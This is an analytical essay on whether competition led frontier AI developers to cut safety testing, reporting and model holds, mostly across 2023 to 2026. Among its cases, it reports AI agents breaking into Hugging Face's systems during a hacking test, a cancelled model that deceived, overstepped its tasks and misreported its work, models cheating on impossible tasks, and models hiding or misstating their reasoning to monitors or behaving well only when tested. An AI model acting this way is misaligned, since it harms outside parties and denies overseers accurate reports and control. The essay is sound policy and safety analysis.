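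### Stand-ins for the safety level

Nobody can observe *s*, the chance that a developer's AI causes no disaster, for a real company, so a test has to rely on things that ought to rise and fall with it:

| Stand-in | Sign of less care | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Testing time | Testers get fewer days before release | Automation can make the same tests faster |
| Reporting | System cards come late, leave out results or never appear | The law may require a report, and a long one can still be uninformative |
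| Delays and withheld models | A company releases a model despite a known safety problem | A company may cite safety when it lacks computing power or the product is not ready |
| Spending | Safety work gets a smaller share of staff or computing power | Companies decide what counts as safety work |
| Written commitments | A company deletes a promise or makes it depend on rivals | It may ignore a promise that it keeps on paper, or drop one that never did any good |

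Spending is the closest measure of the trade-off in the model, but outsiders can rarely see it. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached any conclusions, according to Globaia's summary of METR's November 2026 assessment of the company.

The model is about precautions that slow a developer down, so testing time and delays deserve the most weight. Written commitments deserve the least, since a company can publish or delete them without slowing down.

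All five measure effort, whereas *s* is about results. If a model becomes twice as dangerous and its developer tests it for the same four weeks, the effort is constant but *s* has probably fallen. A longer list of precautions shows that a company has become more careful only if the precautions keep up with the danger, for instance by meeting the standard the company itself set for models with those abilities.

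### What would support the model, and what would count against it

Index points are not the model's units, so nobody can calculate the safety level the model predicts for a developer with a 5-point lead. But if index points are proportional to the model's measure of capability, the original formula can predict percentage changes in safety. OpenAI's lead shrank from 7.5 points to 0.9 in early 2025, and the formula predicts an 88% fall in its safety level if it was already taking less than complete care. If it began with complete care, the predicted fall could be anything from zero to 88%. That range is so wide that the exact formula is almost impossible to refute, so the direction of change is a fairer test.

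The model gains support if a leader cuts costly precautions around the time a rival catches up and restores them when its lead grows again. The support is stronger if several indirect measures of safety effort change together, if developers under less pressure make no such cuts, and if people inside the company cite the rival as the reason. If the model is right, the leader should also first cut the precautions that customers do not notice.

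The racing model loses support if leaders keep or add slow or expensive precautions when rivals catch up and no law requires them to. A company holding back a finished AI model while a rival is level with it would be strong evidence against the racing model, if safety is the real reason. A company cutting safety just as much when it is far ahead would also be strong evidence. But if evenly matched companies still take some care, that refutes only the version in which safety falls to zero. The version by Emery-Xu and colleagues, which includes luck, predicts only that evenly matched teams take less care than a team with a comfortable lead.

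If developers' care over safety rose or fell steadily while the gap between competitors widened and narrowed, that would suggest a cause other than the gap, such as regulation or money.

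## Did safety testing and reporting shrink when a rival drew level?

OpenAI spent far less time testing its models after it lost its early lead, and people inside the company complained about the rush. Safety reporting also suffered in 2024 and 2025, when several system cards came late or never appeared, but the leading developers have since published longer ones, even though the competition is as close as ever.

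The table lists the releases that critics most often cite as examples of cuts to safety testing or reporting, with GPT-4 for comparison. Dashes mark details that are missing or do not apply.

| Release | Rival event before it | Days between | Reported testing time | System card | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | No rival close | – | About six months | Same day | METR's forerunner, ARC Evals |
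| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Claude 3 Opus passes GPT-4 | About 70 | One week for catastrophic risks | 87 days later | METR, Apollo Research |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29 | – | 22 days later | None named |
| GPT-4.1, 14 April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 | – | Never | None named |
| o3, 16 April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 | Under a week for some testers, three weeks for METR | Same day | METR, Apollo Research |
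| Grok 4, 9 July 2025 | None (xAI was behind) | – | – | 42 days later | None named |
| GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 | – | Same day | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | – | Same day | – |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think update, 12 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 7 | – | None for the update | None named |

Critics picked these releases because something about them looked wrong, so the table cannot show how often developers cut safety testing or reporting. The number of days between rival releases is also weak evidence that competition caused a cut, because with half a dozen strong developers, almost every release comes within a few weeks of another developer's.

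### From six months to a week

The first companies to rush were those trying to catch OpenAI or profit from its success. Google declared a "code red" in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public 111 days after ChatGPT's release. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, added a chatbot to its Bing search engine 69 days after ChatGPT's release. Customers could see that the Bing chatbot insulted and threatened people in long conversations, and Microsoft responded quickly, limiting each conversation to five questions ten days after the launch.

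Bing's chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, so some of the public was using it five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4. That makes GPT-4's six months of testing look a little less careful. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and about half of the testing period had passed before the release of ChatGPT started the race. The company may have taken its time because nobody was racing yet, which fits the 2013 racing model, or because GPT-4 was an unfamiliar kind of system.

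GPT-4o was the first big test of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework. According to a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal carried in July 2024, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date and invited employees to a launch party before testing had begun. The staff then ran the tests for catastrophic risks in one week. Three people told the Post that members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process."

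OpenAI had at least prepared for the short window. In April, a member of the testing team agreed with executives that if the results were alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. OpenAI therefore kept the tests and used money to make up some of the lost time, an option that the 2013 model leaves out. The team still had to warn the advisory group that reviews the results that it would have little time to analyse them.

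The team member called the schedule "squeezed" but said a week had been enough to complete the tests. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said the company would allow more time in future.

Eleven months after the GPT-4o launch, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Swan's *Safety Versus Profits* adds that the newspaper had spoken to eight people who knew the testing process, and that some testers of the reasoning model o3 had less than a week. METR had three weeks to test o3 and its smaller companion, o4-mini, and warned that more thorough tests would probably reveal further capabilities or risks.

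The size of the cut is uncertain because these figures measure different things. GPT-4's six months covered all of OpenAI's safety work on the model, while GPT-4o's week covered one set of tests. The few days for o3 were what some individual testers had, and OpenAI may have spent much longer on the model as a whole. But some part of the testing very likely did shrink, since both reports relied on people who took part in it and METR complained in writing about the time it was given.

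It is less clear whether rivals caused the cut. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* attributed the hurry to OpenAI's race against Google, Meta and xAI. But a tester quoted by Swan gave a slightly different reason: "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". High demand would tempt even a company without competitors to release early.

The timing is also inconclusive. OpenAI's lead on Epoch AI's index grew to 7.5 points in December 2024, when OpenAI released the full o1 model, and then shrank. If the gap determined testing time, OpenAI should have tested o1 for longer than GPT-4o or o3. The Financial Times compared only 2023 with 2025, so its figures would also fit a year-by-year decline in testing time unrelated to OpenAI's lead.

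Some of the reported cuts were in work that customers would never notice, which is where the racing model predicts cuts will come first. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, questioned whether the company was keeping its commitment to build special versions of its best models to test for dangerous misuse. These versions get extra training in a subject such as biology, so that testers can see what a determined attacker might get out of the model. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff also told the Financial Times that the company often tested earlier versions of a model instead of the one it released. OpenAI replied that these versions were "basically identical" to the final ones. The version of o3 that METR had access to was also an earlier one.

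### Late cards and disputed rules

Three of the reporting gaps occurred within four weeks in spring 2025. Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro, as an experimental version, 22 days before publishing its model card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card. Swan described Meta's card for Llama 4 as vague. The top developers were within 3.4 points of one another on Epoch AI's index at the time, so this cluster fits the racing model.

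Other cases fit the pattern less well. GPT-4o's card had the longest delay after release of any in the table, but OpenAI published o3's card on the day of release, when its rivals were just as close. xAI had still not published a card for Grok 3 when Swan wrote, and its card for Grok 4 came six weeks after release, although xAI had no lead to protect.

OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025 is the plainest example of a leader reacting to a rival. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared it 13 days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later, with a system card. The work that Altman is known to have postponed was commercial, on advertising and on shopping and health assistants.

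By February 2026 the complaints had shifted from missing documents to broken rules. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher) describes several disputes that the watchdog group The Midas Project had followed. The group criticizes the companies, so the companies' responses matter as much as its accusations.

The first dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on the same day as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Critics argued that under the Preparedness Framework, this rating required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Deep in its report on the model, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI argued that the framework was ambiguous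 and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods. Adler and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the wording was clear.

Another weakness in OpenAI's argument is that the company said it had no robust way to measure long-range independence, so it could not show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. On a cautious reading, OpenAI would have applied the safeguards until someone could show this.

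A week later, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new safety evaluations for any update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When The Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

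Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this model since the update. If so, Google's first answer was wrong, and users had a new frontier model for a week before the company published any tests of it. The inference is plausible but unproven. Either way, Google did not publish the further evaluations its second answer relied on.

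xAI's case needs less inference. In August 2025 the company promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI explained that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. No rival had overtaken xAI that week, so the case is better evidence that the promise had little force than that a shrinking gap weakened it.

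### The developers' replies

OpenAI's main answer to the Financial Times was that automated tests had made the process faster. This is reasonable for tests of fixed questions or coding problems, because a company can run thousands of them at once. It is less convincing for work that depends on people, such as experts looking for dangers nobody has thought of yet. METR also warned specifically that more work on o3 would probably find more. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson referred it to the updated Preparedness Framework, which could show what the company had promised to test but not how long it had spent testing.

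The second reply is that smaller updates need fewer tests. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not at the frontier and therefore needed no system card. The principle is fair, since a slightly better version of a well-tested model is unlikely to bring new dangers, and testing every minor change from scratch would take effort away from riskier models. But the company decides which updates are small. Google said that the old evaluations applied to Deep Think even though its score had more than doubled.

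Developers can also point out that their reports have grown. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, listed where the system cards of several 2025 models covered each kind of danger. The number of pages differs greatly between companies:

| Model | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research | Deception and misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
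| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 15 | 12 | 65 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The table leaves out some further results that Google published in a technical report. Page counts are a crude measure, and important results can be hard to find in a long card. But the differences are too large to ignore, and they do not follow the capability gap. Anthropic wrote by far the longest card while OpenAI was the leader, and OpenAI published more than Google or xAI. Company habits and reputations seem to explain the amount of reporting better than the state of the race does.

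The growth in reporting addresses only part of the criticism. Critics of the GPT-4o and o3 releases objected mostly to how little time was spent on testing, and a company can report thoroughly on a rushed test. Laws also complicate the comparison. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow their safety frameworks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Gallagher thinks is too small to deter companies of this size.

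### Cases that do not fit

Several developers became more open to testing while rivals were close. OpenAI ran its final safety tests for GPT-5, released in August 2025, on the version it released, according to the Future of Life Institute, which addressed one of the criticisms of o3. It also had SecureBio test the model's knowledge of viruses and Pattern Labs test its hacking ability. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the British government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, repeated parts of Anthropic's alignment testing. OpenAI's lead was small throughout this period, so the 2013 model would have predicted less openness to testing.

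Four rivals also let an outside organization, METR, examine them together. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape their developers' control. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, starting just as Google and OpenAI were defending themselves over Deep Think and GPT-5.3-Codex. METR (2026) described in a June progress report how the four companies gave it access to their best internal models. The tests included eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems.

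In August 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were effectively tied on Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) ran to 186 pages. Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it revealed more than the company had to. Anthropic disclosed, for example, that it had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that agents with access to sensitive resources had once run without monitoring. A company trying only to look safe would have reason to leave these out. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed its Astra model that same month to strengthen its security.

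In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists the long reports and system cards among the burdensome steps that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited in October as proof of a race to the top. Something like that race followed Anthropic's pledge to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but found that the agreements fell short of employee-level access.

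These cases count against the simplest version of the racing model, in which developers reduce every precaution as rivals get closer. They provide less evidence about testing time, because none of them shows that a developer delayed a finished model to give its testers longer.

### How good were the tests in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, some outside testers said they had days to study a model before its release, down from weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Several testers often had to share one connection to the model, with a usage limit. These restrictions weaken the argument that automation makes up for short testing periods, because automated tests need to run the model many times. The testers did not tie the shorter periods to particular releases, so nobody can match them to changes in the gap.

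Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed the testers' weak bargaining position. Companies give access voluntarily, Chan told Axios, so "you have to stay on their good side". Axios found other problems that have little to do with haste. For example, a harder test of hacking ability might need unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each whether or not the developer has rivals.

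Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. By then the developer may have been using the model internally for months. In the summer's best-known accident, OpenAI models undergoing safety tests broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. This happened much too early in development for final testing to have prevented it. Apollo sells evaluation and monitoring and would benefit from deeper access, but the accident supports its point about timing.

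Safety can fall unnoticed even when developers test for as long as before. Models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them, and a model that behaves well only during tests would pass however long the testing lasted. In its August report, Anthropic listed as a limitation that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that training may teach a model to do well on alignment tests without making it better aligned, and that outsiders can hardly tell the difference.

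Competition may also affect how a company interprets its test results. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, said the framework had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since admitting to a dangerous capability could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its rivals did not. According to Gallagher, who quotes him, Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments.

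METR's reviews of Anthropic offer some evidence on that point. In March 2026, METR reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026), and in May it reviewed the company's claim that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR agreed with this claim but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how the model was used and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that came out later, including its own tests.

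In their review of 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined a broader claim, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July 2026. They again thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

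Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review and did neither, so the company allowed a harsh judgment to appear while it was level with OpenAI. But the judgment is worrying, because safety that depends mainly on the models being weak will not last as they improve.

A third finding came close to what Karnofsky had described. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) agreed that the July models posed low risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR was not certain, and an honest company could have judged the evidence differently.

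METR saw a great deal of private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold details "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust. Anthropic itself gave competition as the reason for reporting less, although the secrecy may also have kept useful research from less careful rivals.

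## When did developers hold a model back, and why?

OpenAI's testing periods shrank, but developers sometimes withheld or delayed models. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each kept a new model from the public because of their own test results, and OpenAI paused part of its training after an accident. They were close competitors at the time, which is when the 2013 racing model predicts developers will take the least care. But most of these holds lasted only weeks, and two of them came from the US government. Only OpenAI's pause and one delay at Anthropic are known to have slowed a model's development and not just its sale.

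The table lists the main cases of 2026, with each rival's position in the public rankings of the time.

| Date | Decision | Main reason given | Nearest rival | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners | Its hacking ability | OpenAI, ahead | No general release planned |
| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Government order | OpenAI, level | 19 days |
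| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies | Government request | Anthropic, level but with its best models withdrawn | 13 days |
| July–August | OpenAI pauses some training and some work on Astra | An accident, and Astra's hacking ability | Anthropic, level | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| 28 September | OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and unauthorised actions in tests | Anthropic, level | Permanent |
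| Disclosed in November | Anthropic delays the first stage of training for a recent model | Security | OpenAI, level | Not disclosed |

### Holds before 2026

Anthropic trained its first Claude in spring 2022, before the race began, and used it for safety research instead of launching it, so ChatGPT reached the public first. In March 2023, the company explained in its essay *Core Views on AI Safety* that it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. The racing models predict much the same pattern, in which a developer holds back while it is ahead and releases once others catch up. But Anthropic's motive was different. It had held Claude back to avoid speeding up the race, and by 2023 holding it back could no longer do much to prevent that.

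OpenAI's early delays involved products outside its main line and did not keep its best chatbot off the market. In March 2024 it demonstrated Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording, but let only a few partners use it because of the risk of fraud and impersonation. In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed the company's open-weight model for more safety tests, because OpenAI could not recall the model once it was released, and the company released it on 5 August.

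OpenAI did not pause when its models approached the "High" danger level for biology in June 2025. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company strengthened safeguards, widened testing and brought in outside experts. This was less disruptive than stopping and let the company keep competing.

### Dangers found in tests

Claude Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said in the system card that it decided not to make the model generally available because of the large increase in capabilities. Instead, it gave access to a group of partners under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds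 necessary*, noted that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Anthropic held the model back without a government order and gave up sales it could have made. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the 244-page system card was the company's first for a model it was not selling, and Anthropic announced no plans for a commercial release. The timing added to the commercial loss, because sixteen days later OpenAI moved clearly ahead of Anthropic's best released model with GPT-5.5 Pro.

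Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview is weaker evidence against the 2013 racing model than public rankings suggest, because those rankings leave out withheld AI models. Mythos Preview led several published benchmarks, so Anthropic may have been well ahead in private, and the racing model predicts that a developer with a comfortable lead will be careful. The restriction also had commercial advantages, since a warning that a model is too dangerous to sell is good publicity for its developer, and the partners were large potential customers.

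The lead did not last. By 26 June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, while producing about a third as much output. Anthropic had by then put Claude Fable 5 on general sale, but it adopted precautions that customers disliked even though the race was close. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that before the launch, the company, two governments and several outside organisations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. Many users complained that these safeguards blocked harmless requests. Anthropic also began to keep customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks, and admitted that this carried "real costs" with customers.

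GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain with the racing model. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond its assigned tasks without checking back for instructions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It also did worse than GPT-6 Astra on a test of staying within its authorised limits and a test of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

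OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra three weeks after Artificial Analysis had rated the company level with Anthropic. There is no known accident involving the model and no known government request to withhold it. OpenAI could have released it, perhaps with a warning in the system card, but chose not to. The model was supposed to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI had no replacement until GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which still trailed Anthropic's best model on Artificial Analysis' index.

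Two things made the cancellation easier for OpenAI. First, it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two smaller GPT-6 models the week before, so it was giving up an upgrade and still had new products to sell. Second, an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product. Customers would have noticed, and some of them would have suffered the damage. Much of the danger was therefore private risk, which even a developer in a hurry has reason to avoid. The cancellation is good evidence that close competitors do not release everything they build, but weaker evidence of how they would handle dangers that customers would never see.

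### A pause after an accident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. The company then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume.

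The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error, with rewards for success. It produces many of the recent gains in capability, so pausing it slows a developer in a way that postponing a launch does not. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer while the company tried out its safeguards on smaller runs.

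Meanwhile, tests of Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, gave OpenAI a second reason for caution. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which a model can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

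On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and reported that the large training run had restarted on 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after the first warning. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI claimed to have overtaken Anthropic's most advanced models, and that businesses would get access first so they could repair weaknesses.

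OpenAI wrote that its new security rules had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It gave no sum, but it disclosed that ongoing monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI accepted these costs and delays while it was effectively tied with Anthropic, when the racing model predicts that it would hurry. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

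OpenAI could not have avoided some interruption once its agents had attacked another company. Its safety framework also committed it to pausing development of a model at the Critical level, and California's SB 53 required it to keep that commitment. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, places the decision among security incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, at a time when members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill. One of Meta's models had hacked an outside system after a testing company accidentally left the model connected to the internet.

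But OpenAI had some choice about Astra. In February it had read its own framework narrowly for GPT-5.3-Codex. In August it applied the stricter rules to Astra when it could not rule out the Critical level, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model had reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official confirming that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

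Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, mentions three other explanations that cynics might offer for the slowdown at the leading laboratories. The laboratories may want to shut out competitors, cut spending before a stock-market listing, or hide a shortage of computing power. A shortage fits poorly with OpenAI's decision to use much more computing power for monitoring. A wish to save money is harder to rule out, but it does not explain why OpenAI restarted its largest run as soon as the new rules were in place.

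Astra, the model that came out of this period, behaved better in OpenAI's tests. One set imitated the Hugging Face break-in by giving a model very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. OpenAI credits the improvement to several long-running alignment projects, so the pause may have contributed little.

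### Holds that the government wanted

The June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI were imposed from outside, though they could look like corporate caution. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for all its customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order.

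Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It objected that the technique had exposed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also argued that holding every company to this standard would essentially stop new releases. The United States lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Access to Fable 5 returned the next day, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

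Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI, but not ordered it, to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) explained that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the launch, but had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI agreed to the request but argued that such a process should not become the long-term default.

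The general release followed on 9 July, after tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), an unnamed source said the administration had approved the release, but a White House official said that no permission was "required or granted" and that the timing was up to the companies. An executive order signed on 2 June barred compulsory licensing of AI models. It also called for a voluntary scheme in which companies would give the government up to 30 days of early access (Fortune, 2026).

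OpenAI was therefore formally free to refuse, but refusing would have been a considerable risk because the government had forced its main competitor to withdraw two models only two weeks before. Neither company chose these delays and both complained about them, so the delays are poor evidence of how much care a developer takes under competition. They are better evidence that governments can change the race, since Anthropic could not sell its best models for 19 days while OpenAI kept selling its own.

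### Withheld from the public, used inside the company

A developer can keep a model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and still use it to write code, run experiments and build its successor. The developer may even progress faster, because serving customers takes computing power that researchers could use. It loses revenue by withholding the model, but it does not necessarily fall behind in the race to build powerful AI, which is the only race in the 2013 model.

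Unreleased models can also do harm. They were behind the Hugging Face break-in (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). They can be extremely capable too. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

By November 2026, some employees of both companies thought that such models could not safely be released at all. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders believed that researchers could still find a way to control these models. One proposal was to use frontier models only inside the companies, and another was to stop training new ones. The sources described models that hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for the people and programs monitoring them. Several employees feared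 that executives would put profits first.

The proposals to stop releasing models and to stop training them would have very different effects on a race. If companies only stopped releases, each could keep building more powerful models, and outsiders would lose the rankings they now use to estimate who is ahead. Stopping training would slow the companies that agreed to it and help any that did not.

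"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, for a recent model to improve security. If the delay was substantial, it is a better example of costly restraint than the limits on Mythos Preview, but Anthropic disclosed neither its length nor its cost. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

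### A model in which waiting can pay

Most racing models explain haste, so they have trouble with companies that wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, built one in which competition can cause either. Two equal firms each have an AI system ready, and each decides whether to release it in period 1 or wait until period 2. Neither knows whether its system is safe. The outcome depends on five quantities:

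- λ is the chance that a system is unsafe.
- *L* is the liability that a firm pays for releasing an unsafe system. It then withdraws the system, which does no further harm.
- β is the quality of private testing, or beta testing, which a firm can do while it waits. Tests catch an unsafe system with probability β and never raise a false alarm.
- ρ is the correlation between the two firms' risks. At ρ = 1, the systems are either both safe or both unsafe, as they might be if the firms used the same methods.
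- *k* is the first-mover advantage, here meaning the share of the market, above one half, that a firm keeps in period 2 if it released a safe system alone in period 1.

A firm alone in the market earns 1 unit per period from a safe system. When both firms are in the market, they split equally the profit from a safe system and the liability for an unsafe one. An early release also shows everyone whether the system is safe, so a firm that waits can learn from its rival's release as well as from its own tests.

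Suppose that tests are perfect (β = 1) and that both periods count equally. An early release then teaches the firms nothing that a test would not. If a release in period 1 loses money on average, the two firms would earn most in total by both waiting. But a firm that releases alone gains a larger market share later, provided that both systems turn out to be safe. It will release early, even against a rival that waits, if

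(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(*k* − ½) > λ*L* − (1 − λ)

The left side is the chance that both systems are safe multiplied by the extra market share. The right side is the expected loss in period 1. With λ = 0.55, ρ = 1, *k* = 0.8 and *L* = 1, the gain is 0.135 and the loss is 0.10, so both firms rush. If early release secured only 70% of the market, the gain would fall to 0.09. Each firm would then wait if its rival waited, but release if its rival released, because the two would share the loss. Either both would wait or both would rush, and Choi and colleagues call rushing in this case a race driven by the fear of missing out.

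Tests that miss some dangers create the opposite temptation. A real release now reveals something that tests might not, and each firm would like the other to go first. The following payoffs come from the model's formulas with ρ = 1, *k* = 0.8 and *L* = 1, multiplied by 100:

| | λ = 55%, perfect tests | λ = 65%, tests catch 70% | λ = 80%, tests catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 22.5 each | 0.9 each | 2.4 each |
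| Both release early | 17.5 each | 2.5 each | −20 each |
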